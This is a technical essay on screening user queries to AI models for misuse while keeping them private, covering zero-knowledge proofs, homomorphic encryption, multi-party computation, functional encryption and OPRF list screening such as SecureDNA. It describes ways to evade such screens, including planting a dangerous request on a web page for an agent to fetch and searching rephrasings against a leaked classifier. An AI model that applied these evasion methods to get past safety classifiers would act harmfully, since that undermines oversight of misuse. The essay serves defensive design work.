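Models that act as agents pose a different problem, because the proof covers only the text that the user sends, and an agent may open web pages or run searches before it answers. A user could put the dangerous request on a web page, then use an innocent query to ask the model to follow the instructions there. The host would also have to screen whatever the model fetches, because the user cannot prove anything about text that has not arrived yet.

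### Zero-knowledge middleboxes

Grubbs and colleagues designed zero-knowledge middleboxes for network traffic, not AI queries. Many networks have a middlebox, a machine that inspects passing traffic and blocks whatever breaks the network's rules. US law requires school networks to block adult content, for example, and they often do so by checking which domain names their users look up. Browsers have begun to encrypt these lookups, which protects users' privacy but prevents the middlebox from filtering them. With a zero-knowledge middlebox, each user's computer sends a proof that the encrypted message obeys the rules. The middlebox forwards the message if the proof is valid and learns nothing else about it.

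The researchers wrote proofs for three kinds of policy. The first blocks lookups of any domain on a list of two million adult sites. The second requires lookups that the user sends via a relay to go through an approved provider. The third allows only outgoing connections that carry ordinary web traffic.

To show that a domain is not on the blocklist, the user proves that it falls alphabetically between two neighbouring entries in the sorted list. A tree of hashes condenses the whole list into one short value, so the user can prove that both entries belong to the list without going through the rest. This part uses about 40,000 of the proof's 195,000 gates, even with two million entries.

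Once a connection was open, a blocklist proof took 3.1 or 6.8 seconds, depending on how the browser encrypted its lookups. The proof for relayed lookups took 6.4 seconds. The proof for web traffic took 21 seconds, including the work of opening the connection. Every proof was 128 bytes long, and the middlebox could check it in under 5 milliseconds. However, users had to store 32 to 208 megabytes of parameters, and building the tree of hashes took nearly two hours with the team's unoptimised code.

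Other proof systems shift some of this burden to the verifier. In slides for *Zero Knowledge Middleboxes*, Grubbs (2022) reports that Spartan reduced the time needed to generate the proof for opening a connection from 16.5 seconds to 1.7, but the proof grew from 128 bytes to 49 kilobytes and took 227 milliseconds to check. This tradeoff would suit AI screening well, since the host has much more computing power than the user.

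Zhang and colleagues used Spartan in Zombie, the first full system of this kind. On a 16-core machine, a blocklist proof took 0.37 seconds to make and 0.04 seconds to check, and was 30 kilobytes long. They also tested a policy that stops confidential data from leaving a company. It combines five Microsoft rules for spotting US bank account, driver's licence, taxpayer, social security and passport numbers, partly by looking for telltale words nearby. The proof took 0.2 seconds for a 100-byte message. For a 2,000-byte message, it took 6.4 seconds and 10 gigabytes of memory, and was 49 kilobytes long.

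These rates equal 2 to 3 milliseconds per byte. If the bank's query included 200 kilobytes of source code, its computer would need roughly 7 to 11 minutes to prove that the code matched none of the forbidden patterns. Checking for patterns is far simpler than judging what the code is for.

Zhang and colleagues found two ways to reduce the wait. One is to do part of the proof in advance. The cipher they used combines the message with a stream of random-looking bytes that depends on the key but not the message, so the user's computer can prove that it generated the stream correctly while it is idle, before the user types anything. This cut the delay for a domain lookup from about 400 milliseconds to 250.

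The other way is to forward the message immediately and check the proof later. This avoids the delay, but some forbidden messages get through before the network blocks the user. Zhang and colleagues mention a stricter version in which the middlebox forwards the request but holds back the reply until it has a valid proof. This would work well for AI models, which often take many seconds to answer, because the host could run the model while the user makes the proof. A user who never sent a valid proof would waste some of the host's computing power but would get no answer.

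Zombie's main bottleneck was the middlebox, which could check at most 380 messages per second, even in batches of 64. That is too slow for a busy network. It would matter less to an AI host, because checking each query takes a few hundredths of a second of processor time, which is little computation compared with generating an answer on a frontier model.

In other respects AI screening is harder. Grubbs and colleagues assume that the middlebox does not collude with the server, which reads the message as usual. When a bank sends a query straight to an AI company, the same company checks the proof and runs the model, so the proof protects the bank only if something else, such as FHE or sealed hardware, keeps the company from reading the query while the model processes it. The no-collusion assumption is more realistic on a cloud marketplace, where the bank could send proofs to the developer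 while the cloud company runs the model. But if the bank lets the cloud company read its queries, the cloud company could simply run the classifier and report the verdict.

Grubbs and colleagues also chose to let skilled users get around the filter, for example by adding another layer of encryption inside the message. They wanted it to be about as hard to evade as an ordinary network filter, and thought that trying to block every evasion would amount to censorship. This choice is reasonable for a school network, but less so for a host concerned about cyberattacks and biological weapons, because such a host is mostly worried about skilled users.

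### The cost of proving a neural classifier

The middlebox policies match particular names and patterns. A model that classifies queries by meaning is usually a neural network, so the user would have to prove that the network accepts the query.

Researchers have built several systems that prove a language model's output was computed correctly, but for the opposite purpose. *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) is designed to protect users from a server that skips expensive operations or returns wrong results, so the host makes the proof and the user checks it. In *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), the user's input is public and the proof hides the model's weights. A screen needs a proof that hides the input, made by someone who has the weights. The same mathematics can produce such a proof, but the published times are only a rough guide to how long it would take.

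The large matrix multiplications are the easier part, because a prover can show that a product is right with much less work than computing it takes, as in Freivalds' check. One of the matrix products in GPT-2, a 2019 language model with about 124 million weights, involves 75 million multiplications, but the two matrices have only 2.4 million entries in total. Qu and colleagues could prove this product correct in 0.037 seconds on a single processor thread. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes how to reuse the part of the proof that concerns the weights. This would help with screening, since the classifier stays the same from one query to the next.

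Operations such as division and square roots are harder to express using only addition and multiplication. zkGPT has the prover supply the answer and show that it lies in the right range, rather than compute it inside the proof. For example, the prover can show that the square root of 10 rounds to 3 by showing that 10 lies between 2.5² = 6.25 and 3.5² = 12.25. These and similar checks still took 12 of the 22 seconds that zkGPT needed for a full proof.

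The time needed to prove a GPT-2 computation has fallen quickly. In tests by Qu and colleagues, an earlier system, ZKML, took 67 minutes to make a proof. A 2024 system, zkLLM, took 15.8 seconds on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor, and its proof was 126 kilobytes. Qu and colleagues' own system, zkGPT, took 21.8 seconds on a 16-core server with 200 gigabytes of memory. Its proof was 101 kilobytes and took 0.35 seconds to check.

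Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeepProve* that zkGPT proves only a single token of output. Their system proves a whole answer, at 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, an open model from Google. Checking the proof takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. If proving that a classifier read a token took as long as proving that Gemma 3 wrote one, a 2,000-token query would take 23 minutes. Spreading the work over many machines raises DeepProve's top speed to 1,855 tokens per minute, which would cut the wait to about a minute.

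Proofs are now feasible for larger models. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, noze's critical review of published figures, covers results that the company Attestable announced in August 2026. On a single Nvidia H100, a more powerful data-centre processor, Attestable reported 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B, a model with 31 billion weights. The proofs were 4 to 8 megabytes long and took less than 0.7 seconds to check. At that speed, a query of 16,000 tokens, the longest the system supported, would take about five minutes to prove, although Attestable did not publish a total proving time. It also had not named its proof system, which a host would need to know before relying on the proofs, in order to judge how hard they are to forge.

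In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and prove that this model produced each response. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes uses that range from consumer products to checking whether companies comply with limits on the pace of AI development. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the overhead as 70 to 95 times. (MoE, or mixture of experts, means that the model uses only part of its weights for each token.)

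Anthropic's classifier that read the whole exchange added 50% to the computing needed for an answer. With FlashProve's overhead, a user would need roughly 35 to 48 times as much computing to prove a run of a classifier that size as the answer itself takes. A small classifier that used 1% as much computing as the answer would be much more practical, since proving it would take slightly less computing than the answer. The small first stage of a cascade is therefore a more realistic candidate for this approach than the accurate second stage. But without the second stage, nothing would clear up the small classifier's false alarms.

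*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that gives up some soundness for speed. The prover commits to all the intermediate values of a run. The verifier then chooses random paths through the network from the output back to the input, and the prover reveals the values along them for the verifier to check. This takes milliseconds where a full proof takes minutes, and the proofs are only moderately larger. The team tested the method on ResNet-18, a small image classifier, and on Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights. It detected every way of cheating that they tried.

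This method suits a company that serves millions of queries and would be penalized if caught cheating, but an attacker may need only one answer. If the check caught nine false proofs in ten, someone with ten stolen accounts could expect to get one dangerous query through. The method also reveals values along a path, which is harmless when the user checking them wrote the query. If the host did the checking, the values near the input would reveal parts of the hidden text.

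### Keeping the classifier secret

The user needs a copy of the classifier S to make the proof. A zero-knowledge proof can hide the prover's secrets from the verifier, as zkGPT hides the host's weights from the user, but here the user is the prover, so the proof can't hide S from them.

An attacker with a copy of S can test queries against it privately. Suppose that one rephrasing in 10,000 gets a certain dangerous question past S. If the attacker's computer tries 100 rephrasings per second, it will find one that works in under two minutes on average, and the proof for that query will be valid. The same search against a classifier on the host's own machines would leave a record of thousands of rejections. An attacker who has the weights can do better than random guessing by calculating which changes to the text would bring it closest to acceptance.

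Publishing S still has some benefits. Grubbs and colleagues note that an open blocklist lets any user review the network's policy, and that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, requires the providers it trusts with encrypted lookups to publish their blocklists. A bank would likewise want to see the classifier, since even a one-bit verdict can leak a secret if the host chooses the test. Publication works well for rules that remain effective when everyone knows them, such as a list of forbidden domains, but badly for a neural classifier that a determined attacker can fool.

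If the host wants to keep S secret, the two sides have to evaluate it together. Grubbs and colleagues outline a way to do this for the blocklist. The middlebox gives users a scrambled version of the list, which only its secret key can produce. To check a domain, the user disguises it and sends it to the middlebox, which applies the key without learning the domain. The user then removes the disguise to get the domain's scrambled form and proves that this form is not on the scrambled list. The proof also shows that the domain is the one in the encrypted message.

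Each time the user runs this protocol, they learn whether one domain is on the list. Someone can probe an ordinary filter in much the same way, but that filter can record which forbidden sites they tried. The disguise hides this from the middlebox, but the middlebox takes part in every attempt, so it could limit how many the user makes. A host that used a similar protocol could also count how often a user started a check and never sent a proof. An honest user would do this occasionally, after a false alarm or a lost connection, but someone searching for a gap in the classifier would do it much more often.

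Secret policies are also slower. Zhang and colleagues note that they require extra rounds of messages, and that nobody has worked out how to combine them with batching and delayed checking. MPC is the natural tool for a neural classifier, with the user supplying the query and the host supplying the weights. The host could then receive the verdict directly, so the user would not need to prove what S had returned. The protocol would still have to ensure that the user supplied the query that the model will read, and that the host used the classifier it had promised. An independent auditor could inspect the classifier and publish a commitment to it, which would give the bank some assurance about what the classifier tests for without giving attackers a copy.

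### Handing the proof to someone else

A user without the hardware to make a proof might pay someone else to make it. Lagrange, the company behind DeepProve, runs a network of specialised machines that make proofs on demand, and can split one run of a model into parts that different machines prove. This is sensible when the input is not secret. But whoever makes the proof ordinarily needs the query and the intermediate values of the classifier's run, so a bank that used such a network to hide its query from the host would reveal it to third parties.

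A bank may not need help making its proofs, because it can buy an H100 or put a server in its own data centre. Making them is a more serious problem for a small clinic or a person with a laptop, who may have equally good reasons to keep a query confidential.

One possible remedy is to have several companies make the proof together by MPC, but this adds work to an already slow process and is safe only if they do not collude. Another is to make the proof inside a TEE. But if the host trusts the TEE, the zero-knowledge proof is unnecessary, because the TEE can run the classifier and sign the verdict itself.

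The user could also send the query to the helper in a form that stays hidden throughout the computation. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) presents two protocols that build on private inference, in which a server runs a model without seeing the input. The protocols also provide evidence that the server ran the model correctly, which requires processing a few extra tokens, and they are typically faster than zero-knowledge proofs. They could assure the user that the helper ran S correctly on the hidden query. The host would need separate evidence, because a dishonest user could work with the helper to fake the result.

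## Running the screen and the model on encrypted text

With fully homomorphic encryption, the host can run the classifier S without reading the query. The user doesn't need a copy of S or the hardware to produce a proof about it. However, the verdict is also encrypted, and the host does not have the key.

### From encrypted query to encrypted verdict

A toy scheme, far too small to be secure, shows how a host can compute on data it cannot read. The user's secret key is the odd number 1,001. To encrypt a bit, the user adds to it a small random even number and a random multiple of 1,001. To decrypt, the user divides by 1,001 and looks at the remainder, which is odd for a 1 and even for a 0.

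Suppose the screen flags any query that both contains software code and asks how to break into a system. The bank's query does both, so the bank's computer encrypts two 1s, as 1 + 6 + 7,007 = 7,014 and 1 + 8 + 9,009 = 9,018. The host multiplies these numbers and gets 63,252,252. Dividing this by 1,001 leaves a remainder of 63, which is odd, so the verdict is 1, or "flag". The host has computed 1 AND 1 without learning either bit or the result. Adding two encrypted bits gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and multiplication and addition are enough to build any circuit.

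The remainders grew from 7 and 9 to 63, and further growth can cause errors. If the host now squares its result, the remainder should be 3,969. Because that is larger than 1,001, the user gets 966 instead, which is even, and reads a 0 where there should be a 1. Real schemes have a similar problem, and long computations need bootstrapping, a slow procedure that refreshes a ciphertext so that the host can keep computing on it.

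Most FHE systems for language models use CKKS, a scheme that does approximate arithmetic on decimals and packs thousands of numbers into one ciphertext. In Themis, an FHE system built by Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), the user's computer splits the text into tokens and looks up each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. It encrypts these numbers and sends them with evaluation keys, which let the host compute on the ciphertexts but not decrypt them. CKKS cannot calculate exponentials, divisions or square roots directly, so the host replaces them with polynomials that are accurate over a limited range.

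Fan and colleagues set the ranges using samples of ordinary text and add safety margins, because some inputs may still fall outside the ranges. If a host used this design to screen queries, an attacker who found such an input might get a meaningless verdict. The user also looks up the embeddings, so a dishonest user could encrypt numbers that correspond to no text. The host would need a proof that the numbers came from the model's embedding table, or would have to do the lookup itself under encryption.

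However, if the screen S and the model use the same embeddings, the host can feed the same ciphertext to both. The user then cannot send one query to the screen and a different one to the model. Preventing this took considerable work when the user made the proof.

This holds only if the user adds nothing later. Kanpak and Unat (2026) point out in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* that earlier systems need the user's help for every token of the answer. The user decrypts the model's scores for the possible next tokens, picks one and sends it back encrypted. A dishonest user could send back anything, such as the first words of an answer that the model would have refused to give, so the host would have to screen the text again at every step. Kanpak and Unat's system avoids this by choosing each token under encryption, so the user stays offline until the answer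 is complete.

### Who reads the verdict

The host now has an encrypted verdict and an encrypted response. In the toy example, the bank's computer can decrypt 63,252,252 to a 1 but report a 0, and the host cannot tell that the report is false.

As one remedy, the user can attach a zero-knowledge proof that the decryption is correct. As in the previous section, the proof must also show that the user decrypted with the right key, because 63,252,252 decrypts to 0, or "accept", if the user claims the key is 997. The user therefore commits to a key at the start and proves that the query was encrypted with it.

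This proof covers a single decryption, so it should take much less work than proving a full neural network run. It requires no trusted third party, and S can stay secret on the host's machines. The user learns the verdict before the host does and can abandon a rejected query without reporting it, but the host could count a missing report as a flag.

The proof protects the host but not the user. A dishonest host could present some other ciphertext as the verdict, such as an encrypted answer to whether the query mentions a certain merger, and the bank would decrypt it and report the result in good faith. The bank therefore needs evidence that the host evaluated S. The host could supply a proof of the encrypted computation, though this would take a lot of computation. Alternatively, an auditor could repeat the evaluation, since evaluating S on a ciphertext requires no secret key and gives the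 same ciphertext each time. The bank should also report only the verdict, not the score behind it. The score contains more information about the query, and in CKKS its small errors can reveal something about the key.

#### Releasing the response only on a pass

The simplest way to enforce the verdict is for the host to withhold the encrypted response until it receives a valid proof of "accept". A stricter method builds the condition into the encrypted computation. Let *v* be the verdict, 0 for "accept" and 1 for "flag", and let R be a number in the response. The host picks a secret random number ρ and computes R + *v*·ρ under encryption. For example, if the arithmetic is modulo 101, with R = 23 and ρ = 60, a user whose query is accepted decrypts 23. A user whose query is flagged decrypts 83 and learns nothing about R, because ρ could have been any number. The host uses a new ρ for every number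 in the response.

With this method the user does not report the verdict, so they cannot lie about it. But the host does not learn the verdict, so it cannot investigate flagged queries or notice that an account has had hundreds of queries rejected. The method also requires *v* to be almost exactly 0 or 1, which is difficult in CKKS because its arithmetic is approximate. If *v* were 0.01 for an accepted query, part of the mask would remain and spoil the response.

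#### Splitting the key

The host can learn the verdict directly if the user does not hold the whole decryption key. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (Jandali, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Shamir's secret sharing, which hides a secret as the constant term of a polynomial. For example, the secret 42 could be hidden in the polynomial 42 + 17*x* modulo 101, and three trustees could each hold one of its values at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 59, 76 and 93. Any two trustees can find the line through their points and recover 42, but a single point is consistent with every possible secret. In threshold versions of FHE, each trustee does part of the decryption with its own share, so nobody has to assemble the key.

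For screening, the trustees would decrypt the verdict and pass it to the host. The bank has to trust that no two of them will help the host decrypt the query. Even honest trustees need to know what they are decrypting, because the host could send them the encrypted query and claim it is the verdict. A trustee could check by rerunning S on the encrypted query, which takes as much computing as the original run.

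The user and the host could also split the key between themselves, so that neither can decrypt anything alone. They would proceed as follows.

1. The host evaluates S and the model on the encrypted query.
2. The user does its part of decrypting the verdict and sends the result to the host, with a proof that it is correct.
3. The host finishes the decryption and reads the verdict.
4. If the verdict is "accept", the host does its part of decrypting the response and sends the result to the user, who finishes it.

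The host never gets the user's part for the response, so it cannot read the answer, and the user cannot read it until the host has seen the verdict. Someone searching for a phrasing that passes would leave a record of rejections, as with ordinary screening. No third party is involved, but the user still needs evidence that the ciphertext in the second step came from S.

#### A helper

Secure multi-party computation doesn't require the user to take part after sending the query. The user gives one share of the query to the host and the other to a helper, such as an independent company. The host and the helper evaluate S together, and the host learns the verdict.

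The bank has to trust the helper not to pool its share with the host's. The host has to trust the helper not to collude with a dishonest user, because a party that alters its share of the result can change the verdict unless the protocol detects the change. Most published systems would not detect it. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems for running language models and similar networks privately. Of these, 55 assume everyone follows the protocol, and only four defend against parties that don't.

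#### Functional encryption

Functional encryption comes closest to what the host wants. The user encrypts *q*, and the host holds a special key that turns the ciphertext into the verdict S(*q*) and reveals nothing else. The host reads the verdict directly, so the user cannot misreport it.

Deciding who issues the key is difficult. Whoever holds the master key can make a key for any function, including one that returns the query unchanged, so the host cannot hold it. A dishonest user who held it could issue a key for a function that always returns "accept", so the host would need a proof that the key was for S. An independent authority could hold it instead, but it could then read every query. Dividing the master key among several authorities again requires assuming that they do not collude.

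Practical schemes are also limited to simple functions such as weighted sums. Constructions for arbitrary programs exist in theory but need far too much computation to run a neural classifier. A key for a weighted sum reveals the score itself, which leaks information quickly. If the secret is (3, 5), a key for the weights (1, 4) reveals 23 and a key for (2, 7) reveals 41. Anyone with both keys can then solve for the two secret numbers.

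Another disadvantage of functional encryption is that the host can apply a new key to any old ciphertexts it has stored. If each decryption instead requires the user or a group of trustees to take part, they can refuse.

### How much the verdicts reveal

A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information on average. If the screen flags a fraction *p* of queries, the average is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits. This is 1 bit when the screen flags half of all queries and 0.08 bits when it flags 1%. A particular flag can reveal more than the average, because the host learns from it that the query belongs to that 1%.

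A host that can choose the rules can learn much more. Suppose it lists about a million queries that the bank might have sent and gives each one a different 20-digit binary number, which is possible because there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 such numbers. The first rule flags queries whose number begins with 1, the second flags those whose second digit is 1, and so on. Together, the 20 verdicts reveal the number of the bank's query. To learn only which of eight companies the bank plans to buy, the host needs just three rules.

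The host could apply the 20 rules one at a time. In a chat, the model rereads the earlier messages at every turn, so a host that changed the rule each turn could test the same document 20 times in one conversation. A host that reran each new version of its classifier on stored ciphertexts would also collect more bits about old queries. More detailed verdicts can reveal information faster. An alert with eight possible categories and four severity levels has 32 possible values and carries up to five bits, so four such alerts could reveal as much as 20 yes-or-no verdicts.

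The host should therefore fix S before it receives the query, and publish either S or a commitment to it. Each query also needs a limit on the number of rules, and repeated attempts, later turns of the conversation and new versions of the classifier should all count toward that limit. With a limit of one, a new version would apply only to queries sent after its release. Where decryption needs the user's cooperation, the user's software can enforce the limit by refusing to decrypt a second verdict. With functional encryption, users must trust the authority not to issue a second key.

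A commitment shows that the rule has not changed, but not what the rule flags. Even an auditor who inspected a secret classifier might miss a test for one company's name among its millions of weights. A commitment also doesn't ensure that the rule is a good one, for instance if a government has pressed the host to widen it.

### What encrypted inference costs

FHE has become much faster since 2025. THOR, a system published that year, took about ten minutes to run BERT-Base, a 110-million-weight model often used to classify text, on one Nvidia A100. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reduced this to 24.6 seconds on the same type of processor, 15 seconds on one H100, and 4.9 seconds on eight H100s.

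You and colleagues also ran Llama 3 8B, a model with eight billion weights, on 128 encrypted tokens. This took 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. Two months earlier, Fan and colleagues had needed 366 seconds on one H100.

These times are for a single pass through the model, which produces a classifier's output or the first token of an answer. Every further token needs another pass. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) reduced the work by storing intermediate results for earlier tokens, and reported less than 100 seconds per output token for Llama 3 8B. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) reported 33 seconds per token for Llama 2 7B on eight RTX 4090 graphics cards. At that speed, a 500-token answer would take about four and a half hours.

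Park and colleagues' system accepts 4,096 tokens of input but encrypts only the last 128. This suits a user who asks a private question about a public document. It would not help the bank, because the bank wants to hide its code, and 200 kilobytes of code is roughly 50,000 tokens. Running the model without the user's participation is even slower. Running the smallest version of GPT-2 on one H100, Kanpak and Unat's system took 77 minutes to process the prompt and then nine minutes to generate each token of the answer.

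MPC systems must send a lot of data as well as compute. In SIGMA (2024), two servers run the model with random keys that a third party prepares in advance. According to Das and colleagues, one pass through a model with 7 to 13 billion weights takes 23 to 38 seconds, during which the servers exchange 12 to 19 gigabytes. The prepared keys take up another 255 to 419 gigabytes for each query. For BERT-large, a bigger version of BERT, *FuseFSS* (2026) cuts SIGMA's delay by 26% and its key size by 24%.

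Das and colleagues used published measurements to estimate the cost of generating one token with larger models. They covered SIGMA; PUMA, which uses three servers; BumbleBee, which combines MPC with homomorphic encryption; and NEXUS, which uses homomorphic encryption alone.

| System | Time at 7–13 billion weights | Data sent at 7–13 billion | Estimated time at 70 billion | Estimated time at 405 billion |
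|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA, without preparing keys | 23–38 seconds | 12–19 GB | 2 minutes | 6 minutes |
| PUMA | 164 seconds | 2.1 GB | 27 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| BumbleBee | 14 minutes | 5.6 GB | 2.3 hours | 13 hours |
| NEXUS, one query at a time | 28 minutes | not given | 4 hours | 23 hours |

The systems in these rows differ in hardware, networks and security assumptions, so the rows are not a fair ranking. Das and colleagues compared all 1,891 pairs among their 62 systems and found only one pair whose results were directly comparable. The estimate for NEXUS also predates the latest improvements in FHE. If the time reported by You and colleagues for one H100 grew in proportion to the number of weights, a pass on 128 tokens would take about 14 minutes at 70 billion weights and more than three hours at a trillion.

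Frontier models are at the upper end of this range or beyond it. Das and colleagues reviewed papers collected up to July 2026 and found that the largest ordinary model run with full cryptographic protection had 13 billion weights, a record set in 2024. Large models often save computation with a mixture of experts, which runs only part of the network for each token. A host that cannot read the query cannot tell which part to run, so it has to run the whole network or use an additional protocol that hides the choice.

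*SoK*, a survey of FHE systems for language models (Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues, 2026), estimates that encryption slows inference by a factor of about 10,000, so a one-second answer would take nearly three hours. Only a fifth of the implementations it surveyed run an unmodified model with the whole prompt encrypted. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of ways to check AI services, notes that none of these methods work unless the provider runs the protocol, and that most tests use models no larger than BERT.

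A host could already run a small encrypted classifier on some queries, because fifteen seconds on one H100 is tolerable for an important question if 128 tokens are enough. But the host also needs a way to answer the query without reading it. If it uses sealed hardware for that, the same hardware can run the classifier on plain text in a fraction of a second.

### Designs that combine privacy with verification

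Several systems published in 2026 hide the query and let the user check the answer. They run large models much faster than FHE does, partly because they do not keep the model's weights secret.

*Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes a protocol that splits the work between two servers. It allows for either server cheating but assumes that the two do not collude. Neither server learns anything about the query, and the client checks the result using information that the model's owner publishes with the weights. The protocol is 11 to 14 times faster than SIGMA, and the servers do no more work than they would for ordinary inference. A client needs 179 megabytes of storage to use Llama 2 70B this way, compared with 140 gigabytes to run it locally. According to *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026), the client also has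 to trust whoever prepares the checking information, because that party could help a dishonest server pass the check.

Merbaum and colleagues' own system, Maverick, needs only one server. It masks the input of each matrix multiplication, as in the example modulo 101, where computing *r*W for the mask *r* took as much work as the original problem. Maverick avoids most of this work by building each mask from a few randomly chosen columns of a public table. Anyone can multiply the whole table by W once, and clients then obtain *r*W by combining a few of the stored results. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, these masks look random to the server. The check on the answer uses new random numbers each time and no lasting secret, so the server gains nothing by learning that an answer failed.

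The client does the rest of the model's computation and exchanges messages with the server for each round of matrix multiplications, so the two need a very fast connection. In tests with a 72-billion-weight model inside a data centre, the client-side computation took 19 to 27 milliseconds per generated token, not counting the time to prepare masks.

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* takes a different approach, similar to the hidden test inputs of Chung and colleagues. The user inserts three check tokens at random positions in the prompt. The user also adjusts the model's attention mask, which controls which tokens influence each other, so that the check tokens do not affect the real text. The host runs the model on the hidden prompt using FHE or MPC. The user then compares the model's output scores for the check tokens with a table that a trusted party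 computed in advance.

The comparison is sensitive enough to detect a single step of further training, which changed the scores by a total of at least 471. Repeating an honest computation with different batch sizes (the number of inputs processed together) changed them by at most 11. In a prompt of 100 tokens, a host would have only a 1 in 176,851 chance of guessing where all three check tokens were. But a host that skipped one token at random would escape detection 97% of the time, because it would probably skip a real token rather than a check token.

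A second version of the protocol therefore also adds one of 100 noise patterns to the real tokens. A small trained program tries to recognise the pattern in the model's output, and a host that skips a token has at most a 1% chance of producing the right pattern. The program is about 99% accurate, which may be too low, because if its errors were independent across 128 tokens, it would wrongly reject an honest host 72% of the time. Combined with SIGMA, this version took 22 seconds to generate one token with Llama 2 7B and 38 minutes to generate 100. The zero-knowledge system zkLLM took about six minutes for one token.

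Neither the servers in Gupta and colleagues' scheme nor the host in the check-token protocol learns anything that would help screen a query. The user makes all the checks, and they show only that the model ran correctly, so they would not flag a request for help with a biological weapon. Because the weights are public, an attacker with enough hardware could also run the model without a host.

If a classifier were added to these systems, the host would still need a reliable way to learn its verdict. In Maverick, for example, the user's computer unmasks each result and carries out the steps between matrix multiplications. If the host ran S this way, a dishonest user could make up the verdict.

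## Private screening against a fixed list

Private screening takes so much computing mainly because it uses a neural network to judge what the hidden text means. Some screens only check whether an item is on a list, such as a list of stolen passwords or of DNA sequences from dangerous viruses. That takes less computing, and two parties can do it privately on ordinary computers.

Screening works better with a hash that neither the host nor the user can compute alone, because anyone who can compute the hash can use it to test guesses. If the host published ordinary hashes of the forbidden items so that users could check their own, anyone could hash as many guesses as they liked and learn which were on the list. If users instead sent ordinary hashes of their items to the host, the host could test guesses about what those items were.

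### Hashing an item that the server cannot see

A pseudorandom function F(*k*, *x*) uses a secret key *k* to turn an item *x* into a result that looks random to anyone without the key. In an oblivious pseudorandom function (OPRF), the user supplies *x* and the server supplies *k*. The user learns F(*k*, *x*) but nothing about *k*, and the server learns neither *x* nor the result. *Oblivious Pseudorandom Functions (OPRFs) Using Prime-Order Groups*, by Davidson, Faz-Hernandez and colleagues, specifies versions for practical use. Small numbers modulo 23 are enough to show the steps. In this example, F hashes the item to a number and raises that number to the power *k*. The user's item hashes to 4, and the server's key is 5.

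1. The user picks a secret exponent, 3, and computes 4³ = 64, which is 18 modulo 23. The user sends 18.
2. The server raises 18 to the power 5, which gives 3 modulo 23, and returns 3.
3. The user raises 3 to the power 4 and gets 81, which is 12 modulo 23.

This is correct because 4⁵ = 1,024, which is also 12 modulo 23. Raising to the power 4 undoes raising to the power 3 because 3 × 4 = 12, which is 1 modulo 11. Exponents matter only modulo 11 here because 4¹¹ is 1 modulo 23.

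The server receives only the number 18, which it would also have received if the item had hashed to 2 and the user had picked the exponent 6. Every possible hash fits this message equally well, as with the masks in the matrix example. The user could find the server's key from 18 and 3 only by solving a discrete logarithm, which is easy with numbers this small but infeasible with numbers of realistic size.

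The server can build a screen from this by applying its key to every forbidden item in advance. If the items hash to 3, 4 and 8, the scrambled list is 13, 12 and 16, and the server can publish it. The user finds 12 on the list and knows the item is forbidden. An item that hashed to 2 would give 9, which is not on the list. Nobody can test a guess without asking the server, so the server can limit the number of guesses, as with the secret blocklist that Grubbs and colleagues outlined for network filters.

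A dishonest server could use a different key for one user, whose items would then fail to match. Davidson and colleagues' verifiable version prevents this. The server publishes a number that depends on its key, such as 2⁵ = 9 (mod 23), and proves in zero knowledge that the same exponent turns 2 into 9 and 18 into 3. One short proof can cover a batch of items.

A long list is awkward for a phone to download. Google's *Private Set Membership* describes a service that hashes each listed item with a secret key and sorts the results into buckets by their first digits, so a device can search one bucket instead of the whole list. If the device tells the server which bucket it wants, it reveals those digits, so each bucket has to cover many possible items.

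In all of these versions, the user learns the result and the server does not. That suits someone checking their own password, but an AI host would have to trust the user to report the result truthfully. The user also chooses which item to blind, and could blind a harmless one.

### Screening DNA orders

Synthesis companies make DNA from sequences that customers supply. They need to refuse orders for dangerous viruses, but a customer's sequence may be a trade secret, and a complete list of hazards could help someone planning an attack. SecureDNA, a free system that a foundation of the same name launched in late 2022, uses an oblivious pseudorandom function (OPRF) to keep both the orders and the list secret.

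The company's software runs short pieces of the order through the OPRF, then sends the results to a database of hazards scrambled with the same key, which returns any matches. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, SecureDNA flags matches of 30 base pairs or more. Each base pair is one of four letters, or two bits, so the shortest pieces are 60 bits long.

Anyone who stole the key could test guesses about the list without limit, so SecureDNA splits it among several keyservers using Shamir's secret sharing. In the example, the key 5 could be the constant term of 5 + *x* modulo 11, with 6 as the first server's share and 7 as the second's. When the user sends 18, the first server returns 18⁶ = 8 and the second returns 18⁷ = 6. Because 2 × 6 − 7 = 5, the user squares the first reply and divides by the second. The square of 8 is 18 modulo 23, and 18 ÷ 6 = 3, which is what a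 single server with the key 5 would have returned, but neither server needed to know the key.

The keyservers and the database never see the order. The synthesis company sees the order, since it has to make the DNA, but never sees the list. It is therefore in the position of an AI host that reads every query. According to *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025), the system serves honest synthesizers, who want to know whether an order is dangerous. A bank could use the same design to check its own employees' queries against a developer's secret list, but a host that distrusted the bank would need protections beyond this design.

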